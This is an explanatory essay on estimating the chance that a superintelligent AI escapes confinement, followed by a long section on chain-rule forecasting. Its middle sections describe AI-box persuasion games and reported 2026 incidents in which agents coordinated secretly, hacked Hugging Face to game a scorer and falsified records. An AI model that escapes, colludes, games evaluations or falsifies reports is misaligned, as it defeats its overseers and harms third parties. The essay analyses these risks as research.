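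In the 2010 paper, Chalmers concludes that a truly leakproof singularity is "impossible, or at least pointless". People gain nothing from an AI unless they can at least observe it, and whatever they observe is information that has left the simulation and affected them. These people can also let the AI out. If it can talk to them, it could describe the diseases it would cure once released, and if it understood human psychology well enough, it could work out exactly what to say to persuade them. Even if nobody talked to it, it could behave in ways that would make an observer want to release it.

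Chalmers therefore thinks the makers would have to stop information from getting in as well as out. The AI shouldn't have any human texts, and its world should contain as few hints as possible that somebody designed it. He doubts even this would work, and expects a superintelligence that wants to escape "almost certainly will".

Today's developers ruled out this plan from the start by training their models on an enormous amount of human writing. One reader of Wood's post pointed out that an AI growing up in a simulation would need constant data and maintenance from outside, and that ordinary programs have often been able to detect that they were running on a simulated computer. Another reader thought that an intelligence raised in isolation would see people as its jailers. If so, stricter confinement would make an escape attempt less likely to succeed but give the AI more reason to try.

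Chalmers's argument shows that a useful AI must have some influence on people, but not that this influence is enough for an escape. A prisoner who can send out one word a year, either "yes" or "no", affects anyone who reads it but would have trouble persuading a guard to open the door. A company, though, won't spend billions of dollars on a superintelligence to get one word a year. It will want drug designs and software, and each of these gives the AI more influence than a yes or no.

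Chalmers traces the general problem to Butler Lampson, who described a "confinement problem" in computer security in 1973. Chalmers discusses Yampolskiy's view that people should never release a confined AI, even if they have reason to think it benign. He isn't sure he agrees, because somebody will probably build an unconfined AI eventually, and it would be better if the first unconfined AI were benign. If the makers release an AI, that counts as an escape in the sense of step 5 if the AI set out to persuade them, but not if they chose to release it without any effort on its part.

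Chalmers is more hopeful about the early stages. He thinks confinement could give people some time to observe AIs only a little more intelligent than humans. An intelligence explosion would shorten that time.

### The AI-box games

Yudkowsky tried to show that an AI could persuade people to release it. People kept telling him they couldn't imagine what an AI might say to convince them, so he offered to play the AI in a private text chat while the other person played a gatekeeper. He would pay a small sum if the gatekeeper hadn't let him out by the end.

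Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean that July for $20, and both let him out. The minimum time was two hours, and Yudkowsky (2002) says in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* that the second game took about four. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he describes three more games, for which people had offered him stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

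Yudkowsky won three of the five games. Nobody outside the games knows how, because the players agreed to reveal only the result. He says there was no clever trick and that he "just did it the hard way". The rules he wrote down after the second game forbid the person playing the AI from offering real money or tricking the gatekeeper into typing the wrong words. Any release must be voluntary, but the gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time.

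Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He chose his opponents, so the five games weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, a standard 95% interval for his success rate would run from about 15% to about 95%. He won both games played for $20 or less but only one of the three at higher stakes, which suggests that the gatekeepers' motivation mattered. The gatekeeper who let him out in the third game later said that he had been indifferent to the money and still favored confining AIs.

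In some ways an AI's release is easier to win in the games than it would be in reality, because gatekeepers have little to lose by releasing an imaginary AI and can't consult colleagues. In other ways it is harder, because a real guard would have to hold out for months or years against something more persuasive than Yudkowsky, which might also look for technical ways out. The first two gatekeepers had been confident and lost, which shows that failing to imagine a persuasive argument is poor evidence that there isn't one. But the games give almost no information about how often a well-run confinement would fail.

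### A theorem about containment

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) argues that strict containment is impossible in theory. It assumes that a superintelligence will contain a program able to run any other program, on inputs as complicated as the state of the world. Strict containment would require a test that always determines correctly, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm anyone.

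The proof that no perfect test for harm exists is much like the one for Rice's theorem, with harm in place of connecting to the internet. Somebody with such a test could add a harmful act to the end of any harmless program, then use the test to find out whether the original program ever finishes. No method can do that for every program.

A program can contain a copy of the test and run it on itself. If the program then does harm when the result is "harmless" and stops when the result is "harmful", the test is wrong either way.

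The theorem applies to software for an old laptop as well as to a superintelligence, because a general test may be unable to classify even a very simple program. People still use laptops safely, since they don't need a test that works for every possible program.

Like Rice's theorem, this one leaves the makers free to refuse every program that they can't prove safe. But a superintelligent AI would very likely be one of those programs, so they would have to refuse it too. They might instead run it behind a filter that accepts software from it only with a proof of safety, which a simple program could check. This would protect them from that software as long as "safe" had a precise definition that covered everything they cared about. It wouldn't help with advice or drug designs, whose effects depend on people and biology.

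The theorem also concerns programs that may run forever. If a program has to stop after an hour, people can wait an hour to see whether it finishes. Predicting whether it will harm anyone in that time is still very hard, because they would have to simulate the people and machines it affects. But confinement doesn't always require prediction, since an engineer can cut the power to a computer without knowing what its program was about to do.

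The theorem rules out one kind of perfect guard, but it provides little evidence about how likely a good guard is to fail. Someone who thought step 5 had a 60% chance before reading the proof should barely change that estimate.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

By 2026 there was also evidence from real AIs. On July 8, OpenAI began testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of AI agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorized message board. By July 13 they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

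The agents don't seem to have wanted freedom. Many of those that first looked for a way to cheat had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, adds that the agents had a general way to cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. They believed the scorer would check how they had found their answers. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never set up that check.

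This resembles Bostrom's example of the 32 paperclips. Each agent had a limited goal, to pass one test, but hundreds of them broke into another company's systems to become more certain of passing. Their behavior is evidence against Kruel's view that an AI with a limited goal will do little. The agents also recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, so they hadn't simply misunderstood what OpenAI wanted.

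Several facts limit what we can conclude from this. OpenAI had asked these agents to hack something, so hacking a second target was a smaller step for them than it would be for an agent that books flights. One of the models involved was an internal one that OpenAI described as highly persistent. Most agents took no part. If OpenAI launched 20,000, for example, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them, although many of the others may never have found the message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a LessWrong discussion of the findings, quotes an agent that called the activity malicious and decided not to participate.

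The agents didn't act independently, either. One agent started the main message board, and another gave out about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Some risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for the group. A few exceptions recruited hundreds of others here, whereas the 2011 argument assumes that a single exception could escape on its own.

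The cause of this behavior matters for step 4. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to examine whether such behavior comes from particular training runs, and whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances. Labs could probably remove much of the behavior if it came from a few badly designed rewards, but if it comes from rewarding persistence in general, they would have to give up persistence that they want.

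The break-in also shows that an AI can get out without persuading anyone, whereas the debate about the AI-box games was mostly about whether a guard would give in. The agents at OpenAI were far from superintelligent, so a leading lab's confinement failed against systems much weaker than the AI in step 5.

### Anthropic's incidents and the official response

In December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases in which their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Because the companies train their models separately, one company's mistake is a less likely explanation. But both reward their agents for completing difficult tasks, so the incidents could still have a common cause.

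OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot". The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. By mid-October, according to The Next Web, the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both, possibly that month. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research.

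These responses could make later escapes less likely, since companies that expect lawsuits and inspections have more reason to pay for better confinement. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, another investigator's personal account, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. A more capable AI might do the same thing without anyone noticing, or wait until it was sure it would succeed.

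This evidence makes step 4 more likely than not. Agents at two companies have already gone outside their confinement without being told to, and many goals would give a superintelligence a reason to do so. But its makers might succeed in giving it goals that don't require leaving, or treat it well enough that trying to escape isn't worth the risk. They might also give it so much access to the outside world that it has no confinement to escape from, which would make step 4 false without making anyone safer. Given steps 1 to 3, a probability of about 65% seems reasonable, and anything from 35% to 90% is defensible.

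### Whether any escape has lasted

None of the disclosed escapes is known to have lasted. Nobody has publicly reported an agent from either company that kept running where its makers couldn't stop it. METR found that the activity at OpenAI wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, but it doesn't know why so many ended at about the same time, so the decline isn't good evidence that OpenAI could have stopped the agents whenever it wanted.

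A run can have effects after it ends. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that on July 19 five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. A group of AIs could therefore keep a project going even though none of its members lasted more than a few days. If the makers could no longer stop the project, that would be enough for step 5.

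An escape could also have gone unnoticed. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, but these didn't cover all the activity. The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and those agents often made mistakes. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had falsified part of the record, always on a small scale. None of this suggests that an agent is still at large, but the records can't rule it out.

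It is harder for an AI to stay out than to get out, because it needs chips and electricity for as long as it runs, and today's leading models need a lot of both. Whoever pays for the computers may also notice them doing unexplained work. This is probably the best reason to think that current models couldn't stay out for long even if they tried. That reason would be much weaker after an intelligence explosion. If software had become a thousand times more efficient, work that once needed 1,000 chips would need only one, and the AI could run in far more places.

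The makers must also be willing to do what it takes to reverse the escape. They can tolerate shutting down one data center for a day. If they had to shut down much of the world's computing to be sure of removing the AI, they might hesitate, especially if they weren't certain it had escaped. They might also be unable to, since other companies and governments own most of those computers.

Other AIs might help catch one that escaped. Several labs will probably have AIs of similar ability, and opponents as intelligent as the escaped AI would be a much better defense than human guards alone. But the agents in the July break-in cooperated even though they ran on several different models, so labs can't assume that one AI will report another, particularly if both could gain from working together.

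Chalmers would consider a superintelligence that wants to escape almost certain to succeed. That is too high for step 5, because the makers might keep its outputs very simple, and an AI that gets out still has to stay out. But the confinement would have weaknesses that no person knows about, which the AI could look for, and it would probably choose a time when its chances were good. If it has an 80% chance of getting out and then a 75% chance of staying out, the probability of step 5, given the earlier steps, is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. Someone who expects several equally capable AIs to guard one another could reasonably go as low as 30%, and someone who expects a single AI far ahead of all the others could go as high as 90%.

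## Multiplying the steps into one probability

Multiplying the probabilities of the five steps gives the probability that all five are true, but only if each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier steps being true.

### The chain rule

For three events, the rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

For each further event, we multiply by its probability given that all the earlier events happened. In the commuter's 100 mornings, it rained on 30, and the bus was late on 15 of those 30. Suppose the commuter also missed a meeting on 9 of those 15. All three things happened on 9 of the 100 mornings, and the rule gives the same answer: 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.09.

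A common mistake is to use overall probabilities for the later terms. For example, there might be an intelligence explosion in 40 of 100 possible futures in which people have built human-level AI. In 36 of those 40, the makers can no longer predict their AI. They also lose this ability in 6 of the 60 futures without an explosion, so the overall probability of losing it is 42%, but the probability given an explosion is 36/40, or 90%. Multiplying 0.4 by 0.42 gives about 17%, although both things happen in 36% of the futures. This counts the doubt about the explosion twice, because the 0.42 is low mainly due to the futures without one.

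To judge step 5 properly, a reader therefore has to imagine that a superintelligence already exists, that its makers can't predict it and that it is trying to escape. The earlier probabilities already reflect how unlikely all this seemed beforehand.

### Nielsen's ranges

The physicist Michael Nielsen applied the chain rule to Vinge's argument, which he reduced to three events: people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years, those computers rapidly and repeatedly make themselves more intelligent, and this changes the world beyond recognition. The third event requires the second and the second requires the first, so the chain rule's product is the probability of the third.

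Nielsen asked what range of values a reasonable person could hold, and didn't argue for particular ones. He first included committed skeptics and enthusiasts, then only people with moderate views.

| Event, given the earlier ones | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level computers within 100 years | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Rapid, repeated self-improvement | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
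| An unrecognizable world | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| All three | 0.2% to 73% | 1.2% to 51% |

Nielsen left out more extreme values because people tend to be overconfident. In a 1960 experiment, people who said they were 100% certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time. He thought nobody understood how human thought works, or how it compares with computing, deeply enough to justify giving human-level AI only a 1% chance. He also thought a 99% chance would leave too little room for an unknown obstacle or a collapse of civilization within the century.

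One commenter worried that this method would give a sizable probability to any far-fetched claim that people know little about, such as a teacup in space. Nielsen replied that a very low probability is justified for Bertrand Russell's imaginary teapot, which he placed in orbit around Saturn, because people know a lot about how a teapot could get there. Very few spacecraft have gone to Saturn, engineers control their weight tightly, and somebody would have noticed the extra load.

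Kruel gave a harder example in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*. If nobody had studied the safety of particle accelerators, he wrote, a few convincing blog posts might have led him to give a 20% chance that a powerful one would destroy the universe. He would have been wrong by many orders of magnitude. Nielsen's advice against extreme values wouldn't have helped, since 20% isn't extreme. So a middling probability can honestly express ignorance and still be far too high. It is a reasonable starting point for a step nobody understands, but people should be ready to revise it a lot as evidence comes in. For human-level AI within 100 years, the evidence since Nielsen wrote justifies a probability above 0.9, setting aside the risk of a collapse.

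Another commenter objected that the result depends on the number of steps. Splitting the first event into three and giving each part the same range of 0.1 to 0.9 reduces the event's lower bound from 0.1 to 0.001. Nielsen replied that splitting a step changes nothing if the probabilities stay consistent. If an event has a probability of 0.1 and its three parts are equally likely, each part must have a probability of about 0.46.

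He also showed how to catch inconsistent numbers. Suppose a skeptic gives each of four hurdles between building such a computer and letting it run freely a 50% chance of being cleared. The chance of clearing all four is 1/16, so the skeptic is claiming about a 94% chance that people would keep these computers locked up. Almost no important technology has stayed locked up for long, so at least some of the 50% figures must be too low.

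### The claims of 2011

The four claims from the 2011 thread combine in the same way. Their author gave claim A, that people will eventually build a self-modifying program with human-level intelligence, a probability close to 1, and put each of the other three "easily" above 0.5. If A is certain and the others are exactly 0.5, the product is 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. This is two and a half times the 5% that Kruel considered the highest reasonable estimate. If B, C and D were equally likely, each would have to be below about 0.37 for the total to fall below 5%.

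The author leaned toward a probability "somewhat under .4" that AI would wipe out humanity if nobody developed a theory of how to make it friendly. That requires the last three claims to have probabilities of about 0.74 each, which fits with "easily" more than 0.5.

The calculation assumes that each 0.5 is conditional on the earlier steps. The author called each claim more likely than not "given the evidence", which could also refer to the claim's overall probability. Three events that each have an overall probability of 0.5 can all happen together with any probability from 0 to 50%. For example, three separate coins all come up heads one time in eight, but three coins glued in a row, facing the same way, do so half the time.

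A bigger problem is that none of the claims covers whether the AI would try to wipe out humanity. The 12.5% is only the probability that an AI will be able to. The probability that it does is 12.5% multiplied by the chance that it tries, which comes to 5% if that chance is 40%. Kruel doubted that most AIs would try, so he could have accepted every figure used to reach 12.5% and still kept his estimate below 5%.

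### Kruel's product

Kruel, posting as XiXiDu, wrote the probability of an intelligence explosion as P(P1 ∧ P2 ∧ P3 ∧ P4 ∧ P5), where ∧ means "and". He gave this as a reason to call the case for AI risk "strongly conjunctive". One commenter called the formula wrong because the premises aren't independent, and replaced it with P(P1) × P(P2|P1) × P(P3|P2 ∧ P1) and so on, which equals the original by the chain rule. The commenter's objection does apply to anyone who judges the five premises separately and multiplies the results.

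The first three premises are that fast self-improvement is logically possible, physically possible and affordable. Suppose a reader gives them overall probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The probability that all three are true is 0.5, because anything affordable is also logically and physically possible. Multiplying the overall probabilities gives 0.36, which is too low. The conditional probabilities, each given the earlier premises, are 0.9, 0.8/0.9 (about 0.89) and 0.5/0.8 (about 0.63), and their product is 0.5.

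Including unnecessary premises causes a larger error. P4 is that an explosion is the default outcome of building a general AI, and P5 is that people will develop one quickly. If the same reader gives these conditional probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, the total drops from 50% to 10%. Commenters pointed out that neither premise is necessary, so neither belongs in the product. The 50% is then an upper limit, because something affordable might still never happen.

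Kruel was right that a long list of real requirements makes a conclusion less likely. All five steps of the chain are necessary for the escape it describes, so small doubts about each step add up. Someone who gives every step a 90% probability should give the whole chain 59%, and someone who gives every step 80% should give the chain 33%.

### Carlsmith's estimate

The best-known calculation of this kind, in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), concerns a related danger. It estimates the probability that AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning, roughly, an event that drastically reduces how well humanity's future could go. Carlsmith split the argument into six premises.

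| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such AI so that it won't seek power in unintended ways than to build AI that will, but that still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
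| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all the premises. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%. Modest changes to the premises' probabilities can double the product. For example, raising both 40% figures to 57% would bring it to just over 10%.

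Carlsmith made the later numbers conditional on the earlier premises. He gave the fourth premise, that there would be an accident costing a trillion dollars, a probability of 65% because he was imagining a world in which safe systems are much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones and companies have strong reasons to build one or the other. He thought such accidents were a lot more likely in that world. Without those conditions, 65% might seem much too high for an accident about six times as costly as Hurricane Katrina.

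An appendix restates the argument with three premises and drops the one about strong incentives. Carlsmith's probability that safe systems will be difficult to build therefore no longer assumes those incentives, and he lowers it from 40% to 35% because unsafe systems are less tempting when people have little reason to build any. The three probabilities, 65%, 35% and 20%, multiply to 4.6%, close to the original 5.1%. This is some evidence that the number of premises didn't determine his answer, though he admits that he already had the longer version in mind.

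The estimate isn't very stable. When Carlsmith used low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he chose his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later raised to about 4%. Shah considered the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's tiny compared with the overall uncertainty.

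None of these percentages estimates the probability of the five-step chain. Carlsmith's argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion, so it covers disasters that the chain leaves out. But it ends with humanity disempowered, whereas the chain ends with a lasting escape, which might do much less harm.

### The five steps

Suppose the deadline for step 1 is 2100. The table gives a middle set of values, along with those of a skeptic and a believer. For each step, the last column shows the middle result when only that step's value changes, first to the skeptic's and then to the believer's.

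| Step, given the earlier ones | Skeptic | Middle | Believer | Middle result if only this step changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Human-level AI that can improve itself or build its successor | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 13% or 19% |
| 2. Intelligence explosion | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5% or 27% |
| 3. Its makers can't rule out an escape | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 13% or 18% |
| 4. It tries to get out | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 10% or 26% |
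| 5. It succeeds, and the escape lasts | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 7% or 22% |
| All five | 0.8% | 17% | 60% | |

The middle values are illustrative, and the 0.5 for step 2 is at the top of the 25% to 50% range that the evidence supports for an explosion within five years. Using the midpoint of that range, 0.375, with 0.85, 0.65 and 0.6 for the later steps, gives an overall probability of 11%.

The believer's final probability is nearly 80 times the skeptic's, although they never differ by much more than a factor of five on any one step. The skeptic expects shortages of chips and data to prevent most intelligence explosions, and several equally capable AIs to guard one another. The believer expects improvements to keep getting easier until one AI is far ahead of everything that could stop it. Both views are consistent, and the two people can agree that human-level AI is likely this century.

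Step 2 moves the result most, from 5% to 27%. Steps 4 and 5 also matter a good deal. Steps 1 and 3 matter much less because even the skeptic thinks they are fairly likely. The middle result would double if an explosion were certain, but it would rise only from 17% to 19% if it were certain that the makers couldn't rule out an escape. A good measurement of how much each advance in AI software helps with the next would therefore improve the estimate more than another argument about whether people can predict a superintelligence.

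Step 1 matters much more with an earlier deadline. If the chance of human-level AI by the end of 2030 is 50%, the middle result falls to 9%. The deadline applies only to step 1, so this 9% includes escapes that happen years after 2030.

The total should also change as events unfold. With the middle values, it rises from 17% to 19% once somebody builds a human-level AI that can do the work of its makers, and to 38% if an intelligence explosion follows. People who consider the chain unlikely today might have to change their minds quickly.

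A reason to change the probability of one step is often a reason to change another. For example, a reader partly convinced by Salib that an AI would refuse to build a more capable successor might lower step 2 from 0.5 to 0.4, but also raise step 4 from 0.6 to 0.75, since such an AI is more likely to try to escape. The two changes cancel out, so the total stays at 17%.

Multiplying the steps' overall probabilities causes a large error in a chain this long. A person with the middle views gives a probability of 0.45 that the first two steps are both true, 0.405 that the first three are, 0.243 that the first four are and 0.17 that all five are. Since each step can be true only if the earlier ones are, these are also the overall probabilities of steps 2 to 5. Multiplying 0.9 × 0.45 × 0.405 × 0.243 × 0.17 gives 0.7%, which is lower than the skeptic's answer. The result is too low because it counts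 the doubt about step 1 five times and the doubt about step 2 four times.

### Giving each step a spread of values

Few people are sure that the probability of step 2 is exactly 0.5. Someone might think it is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, depending on facts about AI research that nobody has measured well. With the other steps at their middle values, the product is then 7% or 27%. The average is still 17%, so the uncertainty about step 2 doesn't change the overall probability.

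Now suppose that step 5 is also uncertain, and equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. If the two uncertainties are independent, there are four equally likely totals:

| | Step 5 is 0.5 | Step 5 is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2 is 0.2 | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| Step 2 is 0.8 | 19.4% | 35.0% |

The average is again 17%, but the median (halfway between the two middle totals) is 14%. A few high totals raise the average, and the gap between average and median widens as more steps become uncertain. Most of the possible totals can then be well below the average.

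The average changes if the uncertainties are correlated. The facts that make an explosion likely might also make it fast, and a fast explosion leaves the makers less time to prepare for an escape. If steps 2 and 5 are always high together or low together, the total is either 4.9% or 35%, and the average rises to 20%. If one is always high when the other is low, the average falls to 14%. Anyone who gives each step a range of values should therefore also consider which steps would rise and fall together.

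An essay entered in a 2022 prize contest used spreads of this kind to argue that most people overestimate the risk from AI. Its author asked 42 people, mostly readers of online forums that often discuss AI risk, to estimate the probability of each premise in a version of Carlsmith's argument. The questions assumed that somebody builds human-level AI, so the answers should be higher than Carlsmith's. Multiplying the typical answers gave 18.7%. The author then created 5,000 artificial forecasts, each the product of one randomly chosen answer per premise. About half were below 3%, and the essay's summary figure for all of them was 1.6%.

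The artificial forecasts were often very low because one low answer greatly reduces the product, and no high answer can make up for it. Five answers of 60% multiply to 7.8%. If one of them is 10% instead, the product is 1.3%, and changing another to 100% raises it only to 2.2%.

The author got 1.6% by taking the geometric mean of the odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 20% is odds of 0.25. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, and for 5,000 numbers it is the 5,000th root of their product. The ordinary average of the same 5,000 forecasts was about 9.7%, six times as high.

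Readers of the essay objected that the ordinary average is the right one for a person deciding how to act. Suppose a fair coin determines whether somebody plays a game with a 1% chance of winning or one with a 49% chance. Before the coin lands, the chance of winning is 25%, the ordinary average, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, playing gains $5 on average, but a player who believes the 9% figure will expect to lose about $11 and turn the game down.

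When several people with similar knowledge forecast the same event, the geometric mean of their odds gives more weight to a confident forecast of 0.1% than an ordinary average does, and some forecasters think this gives more accurate results. But each of the 5,000 artificial forecasts mixed answers from different people, and perhaps nobody would have endorsed the combination. The mixing also removed a real pattern in the survey, because people who gave a high answer to one question tended to give high answers to others. The summary figure was also sensitive to a few very low answers. Leaving out the most extreme ones raised it from 1.6% to about 7%.

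So the 1.6% isn't a good estimate of the risk the survey implied. The ordinary average of nearly 10% is closer, and it might have been higher if the calculation had kept each person's answers together.

The essay makes a better point, that an average of several estimates can hide the fact that the best plan depends on which one is right. A homeowner's house might have a 1% chance of catching fire each year if one electrician wired it and a 50% chance if another did. If the two electricians are equally likely, the overall risk is about 25%, which is the right number for buying insurance today. But the homeowner should first try to find out who did the wiring, because the best plan is to rewire a dangerous house and do very little about a safe one. Similarly, 17% is the right number for someone who must act now on the middle values, even if they think step 2 could be 0.2 or 0.8. If an AI lab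 could find out which value is right, that person's estimate would move to 7% or 27%, which might change how much they think the lab should spend on confinement.

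## Finding the errors in such an estimate

Someone can multiply five probabilities correctly and still get a bad answer, because the mistake is usually in the choice of steps or in the probabilities assigned to them. Some mistakes make the answer too low and others make it too high, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### Too many steps

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination for president. Silver gave him a 50% chance of getting through each stage, which made his chance of winning the nomination 1/64, or about 2%. Trump won the nomination the next year.

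Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so the result alone doesn't prove Silver wrong. Yudkowsky had better evidence in early 2016, when Trump had passed four of the six stages. By Silver's figures, Trump then had a 25% chance of passing the other two, but his chance on prediction markets was 74%. To get near that, the two stages would need probabilities of about 90% and 80%. Anyone who had given figures that high in advance would have sounded overconfident.

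Yudkowsky calls this way of reasoning the "multiple-stage fallacy". Somebody lists the stages that lead to an outcome, gives each one a probability, and multiplies the probabilities to get a small number. Most people prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list makes almost anything look unlikely. People who have read a lot about overconfidence are especially prone to this error because they hesitate to give any stage 95%. A skeptic who wants a low answer will also be tempted to list more stages.

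A simple test is to split a step in two. Nielsen told his readers that this should not change the result, but one reader doubted that people would keep their numbers consistent. This reader split Nielsen's last step by first asking whether the superhuman machines would take an interest in humanity at all, rather than going off into virtual worlds of their own. If each half were given the original range of 0.2 to 0.9, multiplying them would give 0.04 to 0.81.

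Another reader predicted that if someone estimates the probability of an event, and then calculates it from estimates for the event's parts, the two answers won't match. The reader argued that random errors would partly cancel out over many parts, but that a habit of hedging would make the answer worse with every part. It might then be better to ask directly for the probability of the whole event.

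The five-step example can go wrong in the same way. Its middle value for step 5, that the attempt succeeds and the escape lasts, is 0.7. A reader could split this step into the AI getting out, finding computers to run on, and surviving its makers' attempts to remove it. If the reader also gives each part 0.7, step 5 falls to 0.34 and the total falls from 17% to 8%, although the reader has learned nothing. To keep step 5 at 0.7, three equally likely parts would need about 0.89 each.

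When the two answers disagree, the lower one can be right, because thinking about the parts may have revealed a real obstacle, such as the number of chips an escaped AI would need. But a reader who can't name any new obstacle should suspect that the extra doubt came from splitting the question into parts.

Merging steps is also a good test. Max Harms, who works at Yudkowsky's institute, examined an estimate by a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. The blogger put the chance that a misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%, based on five stages:

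- People build superintelligent agents (90%).
- Ordinary training fails to make them safe (30%).
- Better methods also fail (30%).
- No near miss leads people to shut the AI down (40%).
- The AI is able to defeat humanity (80%).

Two stages in the middle of this list are about whether anybody makes the AI safe. Together they imply a 91% chance that somebody does (1 − 0.3 × 0.3). Many people who would accept 70% for each stage would hesitate to write 91% for the combined question. If they wrote 75% instead, the total would be 7.2%.

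Bentham's Bulldog, aware of the fallacy, replied that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all. This is true, and the chain rule is a theorem. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, makes a more practical defense. Yudkowsky had criticized his estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that people frozen after death can one day be revived. Kaufman answered that each figure was already conditional on the earlier ones, and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He admitted that his first version had so many categories for "other" problems that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure.

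Kaufman also pointed out that businesses use the method successfully. For example, if 20% of an online shop's visitors put something in their basket and 30% of those pay, 6% of visitors buy something. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters there used the method all the time.

These are good reasons to break a forecast into steps. But the shop's success shows that the method works with measured numbers, such as how many people who filled a basket went on to pay. It is much weaker evidence that the method works with guesses. Nobody can count how many intelligence explosions ended with the makers losing control, so that number has to be a guess.

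### Judging later steps from today's world

Even people who know that each step assumes the earlier ones have happened often don't fully imagine that situation. People change their minds much less when they imagine a surprise than when they see one. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the later stages by picturing Trump as he seemed in August 2015, rather than a Trump who had already won a series of contests.

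A surprise should raise the probabilities of the later steps because it is evidence about which view of AI is right. Suppose a reader gives a 75% chance to a reassuring view and a 25% chance to an alarming one. Each of the five steps has a 30% chance under the reassuring view and a 90% chance under the alarming view. The probability of step 1 is then 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.9, or 45%. If step 1 happens, the alarming view becomes more likely, and so does step 2. The table continues this calculation through all five steps.

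| Step | Chance that the alarming view is right, given the earlier steps | Probability of the step, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 45% |
| 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 90% | 84% |
| 5 | 96% | 88% |

The product is 15%. A reader who wrote 45% for every step would get less than 2%.

A common sign of this mistake is that the same doubt appears under two steps. Harms found an example in the blogger's estimate. The blogger expected better methods to work partly because developers can shape an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, but that stage already assumes that reinforcement learning hasn't been enough. The skeptic in the five-step example gives step 5 only 0.3. If this is partly because the skeptic thinks software will never be much more intelligent than the people guarding it, that doubt belongs in step 2. Removing it from step 5 might raise that step's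 probability to 0.6, which would double the skeptic's total from about 0.8% to 1.5%.

Asking how the earlier steps came true helps a reader judge the later ones. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post did this for cryonics. Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3% chance that freezing and storing somebody would go well. If it did, perhaps that was because cryonics had become a large and successful industry, and then most of the later obstacles would be smaller too. Before judging step 3, a reader could likewise write down how the intelligence explosion probably happened. Perhaps experiments were cheap, no government stepped in, and the leading lab was in a hurry. The last two conditions would also make careful confinement less likely.

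Conditional forecasting seems to be a separate skill. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. But AIs did significantly worse when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them on conditional questions about a year earlier, and experts told Alexander that AIs were probably still behind top superforecasters at this. So anyone who asks an AI for the five probabilities should be especially careful with its answers for steps 2 to 5.

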